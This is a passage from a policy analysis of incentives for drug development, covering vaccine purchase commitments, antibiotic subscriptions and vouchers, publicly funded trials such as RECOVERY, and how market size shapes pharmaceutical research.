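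Distant products have one advantage for the donor, which is that neither side yet knows what the vaccine will cost to make, so the company has less private information to use in negotiations. Politicians still tend to prefer products that are nearly ready, because they want results while in office and the companies with those products lobby hardest. Kremer and colleagues suggest launching several commitments together, so that quick successes help sustain support for the slower ones.

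### Tuberculosis vaccines in 2026

Tuberculosis kills about 1.2 million people a year, and new vaccines could be ready from 2029. They could save 7.3 million lives by 2050, according to Gavi's *New “blockbuster” tuberculosis vaccines could save seven million lives by 2050* (2026). The Gates Foundation and Wellcome, a British charity, are funding the phase 3 trial of one leading candidate, M72/AS01E, which began in 2024. But companies still need a reason to build enough manufacturing capacity.

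Emily Kobayashi, who directs Gavi's vaccine programmes, wants governments and health agencies to start forecasting demand, securing factories and arranging finance for new TB vaccines now, according to allAfrica's *New TB Vaccines Offer Hope, but Equitable Access Is Key* (2026). Gavi lists inadequate funding among the risks to the rollout, The New Indian Express reports in *Potential new TB vaccines could save millions of lives* (2026). TB vaccines are in much the same position as pneumococcal vaccines were in 2007, so a commitment should tie payment to promised supply and cover most of the expected demand from the start.

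Donors can also use this kind of payment to influence where companies make vaccines. According to VaccineNation, they have pledged about $1.2 billion to the African Vaccine Manufacturing Accelerator, which rewards African producers that reach regulatory and supply milestones. This could reduce Africa's dependence on imports, which India's export ban exposed, but it pays more for local production than for new vaccines.

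Like an overgenerous prize, a commitment may attract too many companies if AI makes vaccine candidates cheap to design. Suppose five companies expect to share a $1.5 billion fund equally, and each would have to spend $400 million on late trials and a factory. Each would expect $300 million from the fund, so none would go ahead unless other sales made up the difference, though any of them would go ahead if it were the only one. A donor could avoid this by waiting for phase 2 results and then signing contracts with the best two or three companies, payable only if the vaccine is approved and the doses are delivered. The donor would sometimes choose the wrong companies, because phase 2 results can be misleading.

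## Subscriptions and vouchers for new antibiotics

An advance market commitment pays a company for each dose it supplies. That is the wrong reward for a new antibiotic, because bacteria become resistant to widely used drugs, so hospitals keep the best new ones in reserve. Governments have therefore tried paying fixed yearly fees regardless of use, and granting vouchers that a company can sell. Antibiotics are also the closest existing test of cheap discovery without a paying market, because AI has been finding promising compounds for more than six years.

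### What became of AI's antibiotics

Antibiotic discovery suits machine learning unusually well because researchers can expose bacteria to thousands of compounds, record which ones stop their growth, and train a model on the results. In 2020, a team at MIT did this with 2,335 compounds, then used the model to rank about 6,000 drugs and drug candidates. The ranking led the team to halicin, which other scientists had studied as a diabetes treatment.

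| Compound | What the software did | Furthest reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Halicin (2020) | Found a new use for an old diabetes candidate | Treated two kinds of infection in mice |
| Abaucin (2023) | Found a compound that kills mainly *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a hospital bacterium | Controlled wound infections in mice |
| NG1 and DN1 (2025) | Designed new molecules | Treated gonorrhoea and resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* in mice |

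Nobody has reported testing any of these compounds in people. Some of the remaining obstacles are chemical. Halicin contains a nitro group, which makes some drugs toxic, so a developer would have to study its safety closely. Krishnan's team at MIT, which designed NG1 and DN1, asked suppliers to make 80 of its designs against gonorrhoea, but the suppliers could make only two. Phare Bio, a non-profit company, then began modifying NG1 and DN1 to prepare them for further tests.

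Money is the larger obstacle. By the earlier estimate, animal safety tests and a supply of the drug cost about $11 million per candidate, and trials cost an average of $114 million more. Venture investors put only about $150 million into companies developing antibacterial drugs in 2024, or 0.6% of what they put into biotechnology, according to CIDRAP's *We must address the market challenges behind microbiome-sparing antibiotics*. At those average costs, that would take one candidate through trials. Antibiotic trials can cost less than average, but money would still be the larger obstacle.

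About 13% of infectious-disease drugs that entered human trials between 2011 and 2020 won approval, compared with 7.9% of all drugs, so unusually high scientific risk does not explain why investors avoid antibiotics. The compounds stay in the laboratory even though discovery is getting cheaper.

One AI-designed treatment has reached a patient by another route. In October 2026, the start-up Radical Numerics announced that a patient had received phages (viruses that kill bacteria) designed by its Omnii-1 model. The infection had resisted both antibiotics and existing phages, according to Kenneth Bender's *AI-Designed Phage Treatment of Resistant Bacterial Infection* (2026). The phages killed the patient's bacteria in the laboratory, but EconoTimes' *Radical Numerics Says AI-Designed Phages Were Given to One Patient* (2026) notes that the company has not disclosed whether the patient improved.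 Treating one person avoids the cost of a full trial programme, but it can't show how well or how safely the phages work.

### Approved, then bankrupt

If 5,000 Americans a year need a reserve antibiotic and a course costs $10,000, sales would come to $50 million a year. The US gives qualifying antibiotics five extra years of exclusivity, so a new small molecule gets ten in total. To recover $1 billion of trial costs in that time, with a 10% return, its maker would need a profit of $163 million a year.

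Raising the price of a new antibiotic is difficult. American hospitals usually receive a fixed payment for each admission, so an expensive antibiotic comes out of the hospital's own budget, and doctors can often use a cheap generic instead. Selling more of the drug would help the company, but bacteria would also become resistant to it sooner.

Achaogen, a Californian company, won FDA approval for the antibiotic plazomicin in June 2018. The American government had contributed more than $100 million towards development. Sales that year came to less than $1 million, too little for the extra exclusivity to help, and the company filed for bankruptcy in April 2019.

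Plazomicin also shows why it is hard to prove that a reserve antibiotic is better. Achaogen ran a trial in patients with severe infections that resisted carbapenems, a group of last-resort antibiotics, but could enrol only 39. Among patients whose infections the laboratory confirmed, 4 of 17 on plazomicin died or had serious complications, as did 10 of 20 on the comparison drug. The FDA approved plazomicin for urinary infections but rejected it for bloodstream infections. Rapid tests like the one that won the Longitude Prize could help doctors find suitable patients sooner, but they don't increase the number of such patients.

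Larger companies have given up too. In September 2026, Merck said it would stop selling Recarbrio, an antibiotic for resistant infections that the FDA approved in 2019, in the United States, according to CIDRAP's *Merck pulls antibiotic for multidrug-resistant infections from US market*. Henry Skinner, who runs the AMR Action Fund, an investor in antibiotic companies, sees this as another sign that the market has failed. But Brad Spellberg, chief medical officer of a Los Angeles hospital, says Recarbrio hardly differed from its rivals and "was never going to be used". Amesh Adalja, an infectious-disease doctor, expects doctors to miss it mainly when treating resistant *Pseudomonas*, for which they have few good options.

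Spellberg's objection matters for the design of a reward, because a government that paid for any newly approved antibiotic would have paid for one that doctors could mostly do without. But ordinary sales still wouldn't bring in enough money for a much better antibiotic, because hospitals would hold it back even more carefully. A government that wants such drugs has to pay to have them available and judge how much each one adds.

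### The UK subscription

In July 2022, England began paying by subscription for two antibiotics, cefiderocol, made by Shionogi, and ceftazidime-avibactam, supplied by Pfizer. The fee for each was roughly £10 million a year for up to ten years. About 1,700 patients a year were eligible for the drugs, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *First two antimicrobial drugs funded by NHS subscription payment scheme* (2022), so the NHS was paying about £12,000 per eligible patient.

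The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which assesses treatments for the NHS, tried to estimate how much each drug would improve the whole population's health. At £20,000 per QALY, a figure NICE has long used, a £10 million fee is worth paying if the drug adds 500 QALYs a year. The two drugs together would need to add about 0.6 QALYs per eligible patient, compared with the next best antibiotic. They might also slow resistance to other drugs, but a short trial can't measure that. Woods (2024) describes the estimates as highly uncertain, partly because the assessors had to decide which uses of the drugs were acceptable.

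The NHS has replaced that calculation with a points system for its larger scheme. A panel scores each antibiotic on 17 criteria in three groups: how well it works and whether patients need it, its pharmacological benefits, and its benefits to the health system. The first group counts most, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Expanded ‘subscription model’ for new antibiotics to be funded with £100m* (2024). The score determines England's fee, while Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland set their own fees.

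| Share of the maximum score | Category | Yearly fee in England |
|---|---|---|
| 80% or more | Breakthrough | £20 million |
| 70–79% | Critical | £15 million |
| 60–69% | Priority | £10 million |
| 50–59% | Important | £5 million |
| Below 50% | No subscription | None |

Points are easier to work with than a model of future resistance, but payments jump from one band to the next. Raising a score from 79% to 80% would add £75 million over a 15-year contract.

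To qualify, a drug must work against microbes on the World Health Organization's priority list and be newly authorised or close to authorisation. The company must guarantee supply, meet environmental standards at its factories, and stop paying sales staff according to how much they sell. Hospitals still pay an invoice price for the drug. The NHS bases that price on similar products so that a high or low price doesn't influence whether doctors use the drug.

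A contract lasts three years at first, and the NHS can extend it to a maximum of 15, according to NHS England's *Antimicrobial products subscription model*. The NHS can also change the fee or end the contract if the drug becomes less valuable. To an investor who wants 10% a year, 15 years of the top fee are worth £152 million at launch. The first three years account for only £50 million of that, so two-thirds of the value depends on the NHS extending the contract.

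The subscription replaces sales revenue, but the NHS intends to stop paying it when the drug loses its patent or regulatory exclusivity. An AI-designed antibiotic without a patent would have only the UK's basic ten years of exclusivity, which would lower the value of the top fee to about £123 million.

### What the subscription has achieved

The pilot could not show whether subscriptions lead to new antibiotics, because both drugs were already approved. Baltas (2023) surveyed infection consultants in England, and 70% of those who replied welcomed the idea of subscriptions. However, only 31% replied, and their approval is not evidence that patients did better.

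The larger scheme is also late. The NHS invited bids in August 2024 and planned to start the contracts in spring 2026. In June, a health minister told Parliament that the panel was still assessing the products (Hodgson, 2026, *Antimicrobials*). The contracts will now start in 2027 (Marshall, 2026, *Antimicrobial subscription model to start in 2027*). A company in the position of Iterum Therapeutics, an American antibiotic company, could not have waited an extra year for a fee. Iterum announced in spring 2026 that it would close, seven months after launching its drug.

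The National Audit Office, which examines government spending, called the scheme's effects uncertain because the UK makes up only 3% of the world antibiotic market, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Government ‘a long way off’ from meeting targets to control AMR infections*. At about $1.30 to the pound, England's top fee is worth roughly $200 million at launch, a fifth of the cost of a $1 billion trial programme.

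But Britain is paying more than its share. If governments around the world agreed to cover DiMasi's full capitalised cost of $2.6 billion over 15 years, they would have to pay about $336 million a year, and Britain's 3% share would be roughly £8 million. England's two highest fees are well above that. A higher British fee would help developers less than similar fees in larger markets would. But governments in those markets have a strong incentive to let others pay, because they will be able to buy the drugs anyway.

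### America and Europe

The largest proposal is the PASTEUR Act, which members of the US Congress first introduced in 2020 and reintroduced in 2021 and 2023. Under the 2023 version, the government would sign a contract of up to ten years, worth $750 million to $3 billion, for each important new antimicrobial. It would pay the company in instalments to supply patients on federal health programmes, and the company would have to support careful use of the drug. The bill set aside $6 billion, enough for two of the largest contracts or eight of the smallest.

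A $3 billion contract paid evenly over ten years would be worth $1.84 billion at launch, enough on its own to pay for the $1 billion trial programme. A $750 million contract would be worth $460 million, so the company would need other income to cover the trials.

Congress has not passed the bill, and any version still pending when the new Congress meets in January 2027 will have to be reintroduced. Critics objected that the bill could pay billions for antibiotics that add little. Companies often win approval by showing that a new antibiotic is not much worse than an existing one, which leaves officials to guess how much better it would be against resistant bacteria. A more recent bill, the Stop Superbugs Act, would instead have the National Institutes of Health help with trials, according to CIDRAP's *Lawmakers seek to boost new antibiotic development*.

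The EU reform, dated 25 November 2026 in the German Center for Infection Research's *EU pharmaceutical reform adopted* (2026), lets member states join a voluntary subscription. They could guarantee a company revenue or a volume of purchases for several years, with some or all of the payment independent of sales. Its success will depend on the funding and on how many countries join. Germany's network against antimicrobial resistance has asked its government to take part. Voluntary membership leaves much of the free-rider problem in place, because a country that stays out pays no fee and may still get the drug later.

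### Europe's exclusivity voucher

The other new European incentive needs no public budget. A company that develops a priority antibiotic earns a transferable exclusivity voucher, which it can use to add a year of market protection to another of its drugs or sell to another company for the same purpose.

The European Commission's 2023 proposal restricted vouchers to antibiotics with a significant clinical benefit against resistance. The drug would also have to belong to a new class, work in a clearly different way, or contain a new active substance for a serious infection with resistant bacteria. The developer would have to disclose public research funding and be able to supply the EU. The Commission proposed at most ten vouchers in 15 years, each of which could be transferred only once.

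National governments worried about extending protection for the best-selling drugs. The compromise they reached with the Parliament in December 2025 excludes any drug whose annual EU sales exceeded €490 million in any of the previous four years. The voucher's owner must also use it years before the drug's protection ends, which gives generic companies time to change their plans.

Suppose an arthritis drug costs Europe's health systems €430 million a year under protection, and would cost them €130 million once copies arrived. If making and distributing the drug also costs €130 million a year, an extra year of protection is worth €300 million to its owner, the same amount health systems would otherwise have saved. Some patients may also go without the drug because it stays expensive.

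The antibiotic developer probably won't receive the full €300 million. If three other companies value an extra year at €220 million, €150 million and €100 million, the arthritis company only has to bid just over €220 million for a single voucher. When several vouchers are on sale, the price falls towards what the highest unsuccessful bidder would pay.

| Vouchers on sale | Price of each | Antibiotic developers receive | Health systems lose | Cost per €1 received |
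|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | €220 million | €220 million | €300 million | €1.36 |
| Three | €100 million | €300 million | €670 million | €2.23 |

If AI led to many new antibiotics, the price of vouchers would fall. Each developer would get less, while health systems would pay more in total, and the companies that buy the vouchers would keep the difference. Limiting the number of vouchers therefore protects developers as well as health systems.

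The table also leaves out the delay between the voucher's sale and the extra year. If that year begins seven years after the sale, a buyer who wants a 10% return would pay at most €154 million for it. A government that can borrow at 3% should value its future loss at €244 million today. Paying the developer €154 million directly would be cheaper, but finance ministries would have to pay it now. The voucher's main attraction is political, because its cost falls later, in the budget for an arthritis drug, where few voters will connect it with antibiotics.

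A voucher's value has little to do with how useful the qualifying drug is. A breakthrough and a modest improvement earn the same voucher, and its price depends on how well some unrelated drug sells. The payment also comes all at once, so it does not support the yearly cost of keeping a rarely used antibiotic in production. The German network sees the voucher as an incentive to develop the drug and the subscription as a way to keep it available. That division makes sense if a country adopts both, but with a voucher alone, the owner of an approved antibiotic could have little reason to make it.

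### American review vouchers

The United States has rewarded some drug developers with faster reviews instead of exclusivity. Since 2007, a company that wins approval for a drug against certain tropical diseases has been able to earn a priority review voucher. Congress later extended the vouchers to drugs for rare childhood diseases and for threats such as smallpox. The holder can sell the voucher or use it to shorten the review of a different drug by about four months.

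That can be worth a lot, since a drug with a profit of $1 billion a year would earn about $333 million in four months. The first sale of a voucher, in 2014, was for $67.5 million, and AbbVie paid $350 million for one in 2015. As companies earned more vouchers, the price fell to around $100 million, as one would expect from the European example. It rose to about $150 million after the childhood-disease programme lapsed in December 2024. Congress revived that programme in early 2026.

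These vouchers don't delay generics, so they cost health systems much less than Europe's will. But they take up reviewers' time, and the FDA may have to set aside a more important drug to meet the review deadline for one whose owner bought a voucher.

The evidence that review vouchers led to new drugs is weak. In 2020 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, found only a few studies, most of which reported little or no effect on drug development. A 2019 study of the childhood-disease programme by Thomas Hwang and colleagues found no increase in the number of drugs starting trials, though more moved from phase 1 to phase 2. Drug companies told the auditors that vouchers influenced their decisions, but the companies benefit if the programmes continue.

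A voucher can reward a company for winning approval of an old drug instead of developing a new one. Doctors abroad had used miltefosine for years against leishmaniasis, a parasitic disease, before Knight Therapeutics won American approval for it in 2014. Knight had done little of the original research, but it received a voucher and sold it to Gilead for $125 million. Congress later required new clinical studies for tropical disease vouchers.

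Companies cannot sell vouchers from the FDA's newer national priority scheme, so a small firm cannot use one to fund its trials. Agency officials choose the recipients and can reward lower prices or domestic manufacturing as well as medical need, which gives them far more discretion than the older programmes do. One of the first vouchers went to USAntibiotics for making Augmentin XR in Tennessee, and the FDA approved the application in about two months. The approval may help secure supply, but the drug is a version of an antibiotic doctors have used since the 1980s.

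## Public funding of clinical trials

A government could pay to test drugs such as halicin, which companies have little reason to take into human trials, and let any company make the ones that work. Public funding would also suit the unpatentable drugs that Roin found companies drop. But the government would have to choose which candidates to test, and it would pay before knowing whether any worked.

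### Baker's plan

In *The Benefits and Savings from Publicly-Funded Clinical Trials of Prescription Drugs*, the economist Dean Baker (2008) described how public funding could replace most company-funded trials. The American government would hire competing private firms on contracts of 8 to 12 years, and the firms would choose which drugs to test by how much each might improve public health. Several firms would cover each field, so that one could test a drug another had overlooked. The firms could have no financial ties to drug companies, and they would have to publish their correspondence with those companies and all their trial data, except details that could identify patients.

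Baker's main argument is that a company testing its own drug gains from exaggerating its benefits. He also expects contractors to waste less money on near-copies and to compare new drugs with existing ones.

He estimated the cost at $20 billion a year in 2007 and proposed to cover it by cutting the prices paid by Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, by 40%. Over ten years, he projected savings of $547.5 billion against trial costs of $496.8 billion. The margin is thin, since a 36% cut would have fallen about $4 billion short of the trial costs. Medicare has paid negotiated prices for ten widely used drugs since January 2026, so the government already has part of the saving.

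Drug companies would keep their patents under this plan. A later pilot proposal, the Center for Economic and Policy Research's *Publicly Funded Clinical Trials*, would give the approved drugs no exclusivity, so companies could sell them as generics. *Use of Public Research and Manufacturing Enterprises to Lower Prescription Drug Prices* goes further and calls for public bodies that develop, test and make new drugs.

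### Choosing drugs and stopping trials

Politicians may favour diseases with well-organised patient groups, and officials who fear blame for failures may avoid risky ideas. Baker's contractors would reduce politicians' influence over these choices, but they would still want to please whoever renewed their contracts. Like any public funder, they might also have turned down zasocitinib. Baker would let a company pay for a trial the contractors refused, but he expects lower drug prices would usually make this unprofitable.

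Trials without a company behind them can also duplicate each other. Glasziou, Sanders and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical trials and their impact on policy during COVID-19*, cite a count of more than 250 trials of hydroxychloroquine by August 2020. The malaria drug turned out not to help against Covid-19. Britain avoided some of this waste by prioritising Covid-19 studies through a single national process.

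A contractor also has less reason than a company to stop a failing project. If a drug has a 20% chance of approval and its phase 3 programme would cost $255 million, a company spending its own money should stop unless approval is worth at least $1.3 billion. A contractor with a 10% profit margin earns about $25 million by continuing and nothing by stopping. The government would therefore need to pay for clear answers, including negative ones, or let an independent committee decide whether to continue.

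Platform trials make it easier to stop testing a drug, because the same hospitals and staff can move on to the next one. These trials test several drugs side by side under one set of rules, adding and dropping drugs as results arrive. Glasziou and colleagues report that the six largest Covid-19 platforms tested about 50 treatments and closed more than half of those comparisons.

### RECOVERY

In March 2020, researchers at the University of Oxford began RECOVERY, a publicly funded platform trial for people in hospital with Covid-19. It enrolled 49,000 patients at 186 hospitals, tested 18 treatments and found four that worked, according to *Evidence for the People* (2024) by Landray, who co-led the trial.

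The researchers kept the extra work for hospitals small. Staff entered a few details online, and a computer assigned each patient at random to usual care alone or usual care plus a drug. There was no placebo. Staff completed one follow-up form when the patient left hospital, died or reached 28 days, and the researchers took further information from routine health records.

One of the drugs was dexamethasone, a cheap steroid that many treatment guidelines then advised against for Covid-19. Horby, Lim and colleagues (2020) compared 2,104 patients assigned to it with 4,321 assigned to usual care alone.

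| Breathing support at the start | Died within 28 days, dexamethasone | Died within 28 days, usual care |
|---|---|---|
| Ventilator | 29.3% | 41.4% |
| Oxygen only | 23.3% | 26.2% |
| None | 17.8% | 14.0% |
| All patients | 22.9% | 25.7% |

Dexamethasone prevented about one death for every eight patients treated on ventilators. It did not help patients who needed no breathing support, and the higher death rate among those who received it could be due to chance. A trial of a few hundred people could not have reliably shown this difference between the groups, but RECOVERY recruited enough patients in under 12 weeks. UKRI's *The RECOVERY trial* reports an estimate that the drug saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide.

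Landray estimates that RECOVERY cost roughly $500 per patient, or about $25 million in total, compared with about $41,000 per patient in a typical pivotal trial. Most trials could not save nearly that much. RECOVERY's patients were already in hospital, a publicly funded research network supported the sites, and patients had to be followed for only 28 days to get the main result. A typical pivotal trial requires 11 clinic visits per patient at around $3,700 each, which accounts for almost all of the $41,000. Doctors and patients in RECOVERY also knew who was getting the drug, which matters little when researchers are counting deaths but could badly distort a trial of a painkiller.

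Spending more on RECOVERY might have been worthwhile, because it enrolled only about 15% of eligible patients. *Improving patient recruitment to randomised trials can be cost-effective* (Gkekas, Ronaldson and colleagues, 2025) modelled giving each hospital two more research nurses, at a cost of about £14 million for a year. If that had raised enrolment to 50%, the dexamethasone result could have come in April instead of June and saved at least 2,620 more lives. It estimated a net benefit of £14 million after paying the nurses, valuing a QALY at £20,000, but nobody tested whether the nurses could have recruited that quickly.

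### An asthma inhaler for Covid-19

PRINCIPLE, another publicly funded British trial, tested mostly older drugs in people who were ill with Covid-19 at home. One was inhaled budesonide, an asthma drug whose original patent expired long ago. Older people and those over 50 with certain other illnesses could join online or through their doctor, and the team sent inhalers to their homes.

People using budesonide reported recovering in about 12 days, compared with 15 on usual care. About 7% went to hospital or died, compared with 9% on usual care, a difference that could have been due to chance. The faster recovery is less certain than RECOVERY's death counts because participants knew what they were taking and judged for themselves when they felt better.

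Glasziou and colleagues report that PRINCIPLE cost about $2.2 million for 9,724 patients across all its drugs, or $226 per patient. This figure may include only the first grant, since their figure for RECOVERY, $2.8 million, is close to that trial's founding grant of £2.1 million and far below the total that Landray's estimate implies. But even ten times the reported cost of PRINCIPLE would be less than a tenth of the cost of an average phase 3 programme. As with other new uses of old drugs, a company would have had little reason to pay for PRINCIPLE.

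### A pill for sleeping sickness

RECOVERY and PRINCIPLE mostly tested existing drugs. The Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative (DNDi), a non-profit in Geneva, has used money from governments and charities to take new drugs to approval. One is fexinidazole for sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that is usually fatal without treatment. The German company Hoechst had worked on the compound but dropped it in the 1980s, and DNDi rediscovered it in 2005 while searching through old compounds.

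The main trial enrolled 394 patients in the Democratic Republic of Congo and the Central African Republic. It compared ten days of fexinidazole pills with the standard treatment, which included hospital infusions. After 18 months, treatment had succeeded in 91% of patients on fexinidazole and 98% of those on the standard treatment. European regulators endorsed the pills in 2018 because clinics without hospital beds could use them.

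DNDi puts the cost of developing fexinidazole at about €55 million. In 2019 it estimated that it spends €60 million to €190 million to develop a new drug, including the cost of failures, and €4 million to €32 million to develop a new combination or form of existing drugs. These figures leave out the return an investor would want and much of the work that partner companies contribute free. Sanofi, for example, manufactured fexinidazole and took it through regulatory review. They also leave out what Hoechst had already spent on the drug.

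DNDi has shown that a non-profit organisation can choose a drug, test it and get it approved without expecting profits from sales. Its costs are a poor guide to what a heart drug would cost, because trials of drugs for infections need far fewer patients and can show within months whether the drug clears the infection.

### Why trials cost so much

The numbers of patients and visits explain most of the variation in what pivotal trials cost, and administration explains much of the rest.

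| Source of cost | What the money pays for | What could reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Recruitment | Searching records and approaching people who often cannot or will not join | AI searches, shorter consent forms |
| Site contracts | Negotiations, ethics reviews and training at each hospital | Permanent networks with shared contracts and reviews |
| Monitoring | Checking trial data against medical records | Central checks for odd patterns, with visits only where needed |
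| Follow-up | Clinic visits and tests, sometimes for years | Routine health records, reliable early signs of benefit |

Landray reports that monitoring and auditing make up 25% to 40% of trial costs. If that share held across all phases, halving the cost of monitoring and auditing would save $120 million to $190 million of the $965 million in trial spending behind each approved drug. The FDA has signalled since 2013 that companies may concentrate their checks on the biggest risks, but many still check far more.

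The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, collected proposals for cheaper trials in its Clinical Trial Abundance project. In one, Landray calls for strict limits on the length of consent forms, which averaged 8,000 words in four large Covid-19 trials. Other contributors want regulators to allow higher pay for volunteers, and want the government to build shared platforms for rare diseases.

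A shared platform needs fewer volunteers and less money than separate trials. Four separate trials, each with 1,000 people on the drug and 1,000 in a comparison group, need 8,000 volunteers. If the four drugs share one comparison group of 2,000, the platform needs 6,000. But companies have to accept common rules and the risk that their drugs will be compared directly with their rivals' drugs.

Simpler rules could also speed up the first tests in people. In Australia, an ethics committee approves most early trials, and sponsors only have to notify the regulator. Teslo reports that trials there can start about twice as fast as in the United States, although this estimate comes from informal interviews. Duke-Margolis (2026) also recommends clearer American requirements for first human tests. The FDA's review takes only 30 days, so most of the time saved would have to come from preparing a smaller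 application.

None of these changes shortens the wait for a slow disease to progress. Dapagliflozin reached the American market as a diabetes drug in 2014, but its approval for heart failure took six more years, even though the drug and much of its safety data already existed.

### Finding patients with AI

The evidence for AI in clinical trials is strongest so far for recruitment. *Towards AI-Assisted Clinical Trial Matching* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested TrialGPT 2.0, which reads a patient's notes and ranks the trials that might suit them. In 288 past cases, the tool cut the time clinicians spent screening by 55%.

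The team then used it alongside the normal process at a cancer centre in Illinois for six months. Doctors there reviewed 27 patients, and the number with at least one recommended trial rose from 11 to 21, an increase of 91%. The study counted recommendations, but a patient may still decline a trial or fail its medical tests.

In a randomised trial at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston, researchers divided about 4,500 possible candidates for a heart-failure trial between manual and AI-assisted screening. Staff enrolled 35 people with AI and 19 without it. That is a large improvement, but even with AI, fewer than 2% of the people screened joined the trial. Software can find eligible patients much sooner, but staff still have to reach them, explain the trial and get their consent.

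### Tax credits and shared savings

Governments can also pay part of the cost of trials and let companies choose which drugs to test. A research tax credit lets a company subtract a share of its trial spending from its tax bill, whether or not the drug works. The 25% credit for rare-disease drugs would save a company about $64 million on a $255 million phase 3 programme. The company would still lose the rest if the drug failed, so it would have good reason to stop a weak project. Yin's study of the Orphan Drug Act suggests that credits lead to more trials.

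The company also keeps its exclusivity, so taxpayers help to pay for the trial and patients still face the full price. Credits are worth less to a start-up with no taxable profit. If it had to wait eight years to use the $64 million credit, that credit would be worth only about $30 million to investors who want a 10% annual return. Australia solves this by refunding 43.5% of eligible research spending to small companies, in cash if they owe no tax. That would return about $11 million of the cost of an average phase 1 trial.

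A health system could instead repay a trial's funder out of the money the result saves. Suppose 10,000 patients take a brand-name drug costing $10,000 a year, and a $500 generic might work as well. An investor pays $20 million for a three-year trial with an even chance of showing that it does. To give the investor an average return of 10% a year, the health system must promise to pay about $53 million if the generic proves as good. If 6,000 patients then switch, the health system saves $57 million a year and recovers the payment within the first year.

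Price gaps that large occur. In 2011, a trial funded by the US National Eye Institute found that Avastin, at about $50 a dose, preserved sight as well as Lucentis, at about $2,000. But health systems have rarely tried contracts that tie payment for a drug trial to the savings it produces. Under such a contract, other buyers would benefit from the result without contributing, and the parties would have to agree on how many patients switched because of the trial.

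The contract also rewards only drugs that lower spending. In the economic studies that Glasziou and colleagues collected, dexamethasone cost from $174 per death avoided to $5,208 per QALY. This is excellent value but still a net cost, so a contract that pays only for savings would have paid nothing for RECOVERY's most important finding.

### A trial network for antibiotics

The Stop Superbugs Act would require the head of the National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases to fund a clinical research network run by the Antibiotic Resistance Leadership Group. According to CIDRAP, the network would recruit trial patients quickly, reach people outside major hospitals, test new antibiotics alongside better diagnostics, and develop ways for patients to report their own results.

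The U.S. Congress' *Stop Superbugs Act* (2026) records that Senators Maggie Hassan, a Democrat, and Roger Marshall, a Republican, introduced the bill on August 4 and it went to the Senate health committee. AIP's *Stop Superbugs Act of 2026* (2026) lists no later action. The bill will lapse in January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. It would authorise "such sums as may be necessary", according to PolicyRisk, so Congress would still have to decide how much to spend.

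A permanent trial network might have helped Achaogen find more patients for its plazomicin trial, but it would not have made hospitals buy the drug. A publicly tested antibiotic would still need subscription payments or a public manufacturer to keep it available.

### Paying for fifty drugs a year

The table shows the estimated cost to a public fund of the trials behind 50 new drugs a year, about the current rate of FDA approvals. The estimates use DiMasi's figures, adjusted for a rise of about 40% in general prices since 2013.

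| Assumption | Trial spending per approved drug | Fund needed each year |
|---|---|---|
| Today's success rates | $1.35 billion | $68 billion |
| Half as many phase 2 failures | $1.0 billion | $50 billion |
| Weaker candidates, 8.2% of which win approval | $1.95 billion | $98 billion |

The fund would need to be larger than the budget of the National Institutes of Health, about $48 billion. Mulcahy and colleagues estimate a much lower mean direct cost of $369 million per new drug, or $18 billion for 50, but that excludes the drugs that failed. A fund budgeted on that figure would run out of money long before it had 50 approvals.

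Public funding would make trials cheaper to finance. By the time of approval, a 10.5% annual return adds about 51% to what investors have spent on trials, while government borrowing at 3% would add about 13%. But taxpayers would bear the losses on failed drugs.

Americans spent about $487 billion on medicines in 2024 after discounts, according to the data company IQVIA. Roughly $400 billion of that, more than four-fifths, went on brand-name drugs, some of which have lost their patents. A $68 billion fund would pay for itself if it eventually lowered spending on brand-name drugs by about 17%. Generics are cheaper than brand-name drugs by far more than 17%, so the long-run saving could be large, even after paying for discovery and factories. Other countries would get the cheap drugs too, whether or not they contributed.

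But the savings would come late. If trials and review took seven years, the government would spend about $475 billion before the first cheap drugs arrived, while patients kept paying full price for the old ones. Baker avoids this gap by cutting Medicare's drug prices as the trials begin, but that would take revenue from companies that had already paid for their own trials under the old rules. A smaller fund of $1.35 billion a year could yield about one approval a year on average, and it could start with drugs that no company plans to test.

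## Which diseases and drugs each payment rule favours

A public fund that starts with drugs no company plans to test has to identify them. Companies choose which drugs to test mainly by how much a drug is likely to sell, how long its trials will take and how long copies will stay off the market. Each payment rule changes at least one of these, so it also changes which diseases get new drugs.

### How closely research follows sales

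The effect of sales on research is hard to measure because a good new drug also creates sales. Acemoglu and Linn (2004), in *Market Size in Innovation*, avoided this problem by studying the ageing of the American baby boomers, which drug companies did not cause. They estimated how much people of each age spent on each type of drug, held those patterns fixed, and calculated how each market would have changed as the population aged and incomes rose.

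As the baby boomers reached middle age, companies launched more drugs for the middle-aged and fewer for the young. When a potential market grew by 1%, the number of new non-generic drugs rose by about 4%, and the number of drugs with new active ingredients rose by 4% to 6%. Other data suggested that actual sales also rose by about 4% when the potential market grew by 1%, so new drugs increased roughly in proportion to sales.

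Dubois, de Mouzon and colleagues (2015), in *Market size and pharmaceutical innovation*, found a much weaker response. They used sales data from 14 countries and isolated changes in demand caused by national income and the number of people dying of each type of disease. A 10% larger market brought only 2.3% more new drugs. On average, each additional drug required another $2.5 billion in revenue.

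Dubois and colleagues suggest that companies use up the easiest ideas first, or that rivals cut into each other's profits as more drugs enter a market. They report that most earlier studies estimated that a 10% larger market leads to about 5% more new drugs. Pfizer helped to fund the research institute where two of them worked, but a drug company would hardly want them to find a weak response, since that suggests price cuts do less damage to research.

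Both studies count drugs, so the fifth treatment for a disease counts as much as the first. The extra drugs that a bigger market attracts may bring smaller health gains than the earlier ones.

The market seems to have the most influence when someone has to pay for trials. Medicare began covering prescription drugs in 2006, which increased demand for the drugs that older Americans use. Dubois and colleagues cite an estimate that early-stage trials rose by 2.8% for each 1% increase in market size. In *Market Size and Research*, Byrski, Gaessler and Higgins (2021) found no such effect over the following decade on biomedical research, the work that comes before drug development. Scientists may therefore keep producing ideas for unprofitable diseases, but companies may never test them.

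### The bias against long trials

Two prostate cancer trials published in 2011 took three years and 18 years. Cougar Biotechnology, a private company, paid for the shorter one, which enrolled men whose cancer had spread and followed them for about a year. The US National Cancer Institute paid for the longer one, in men with early cancer. Most of these men could expect to live for many years, so it took more time to show that treatment extended their lives.

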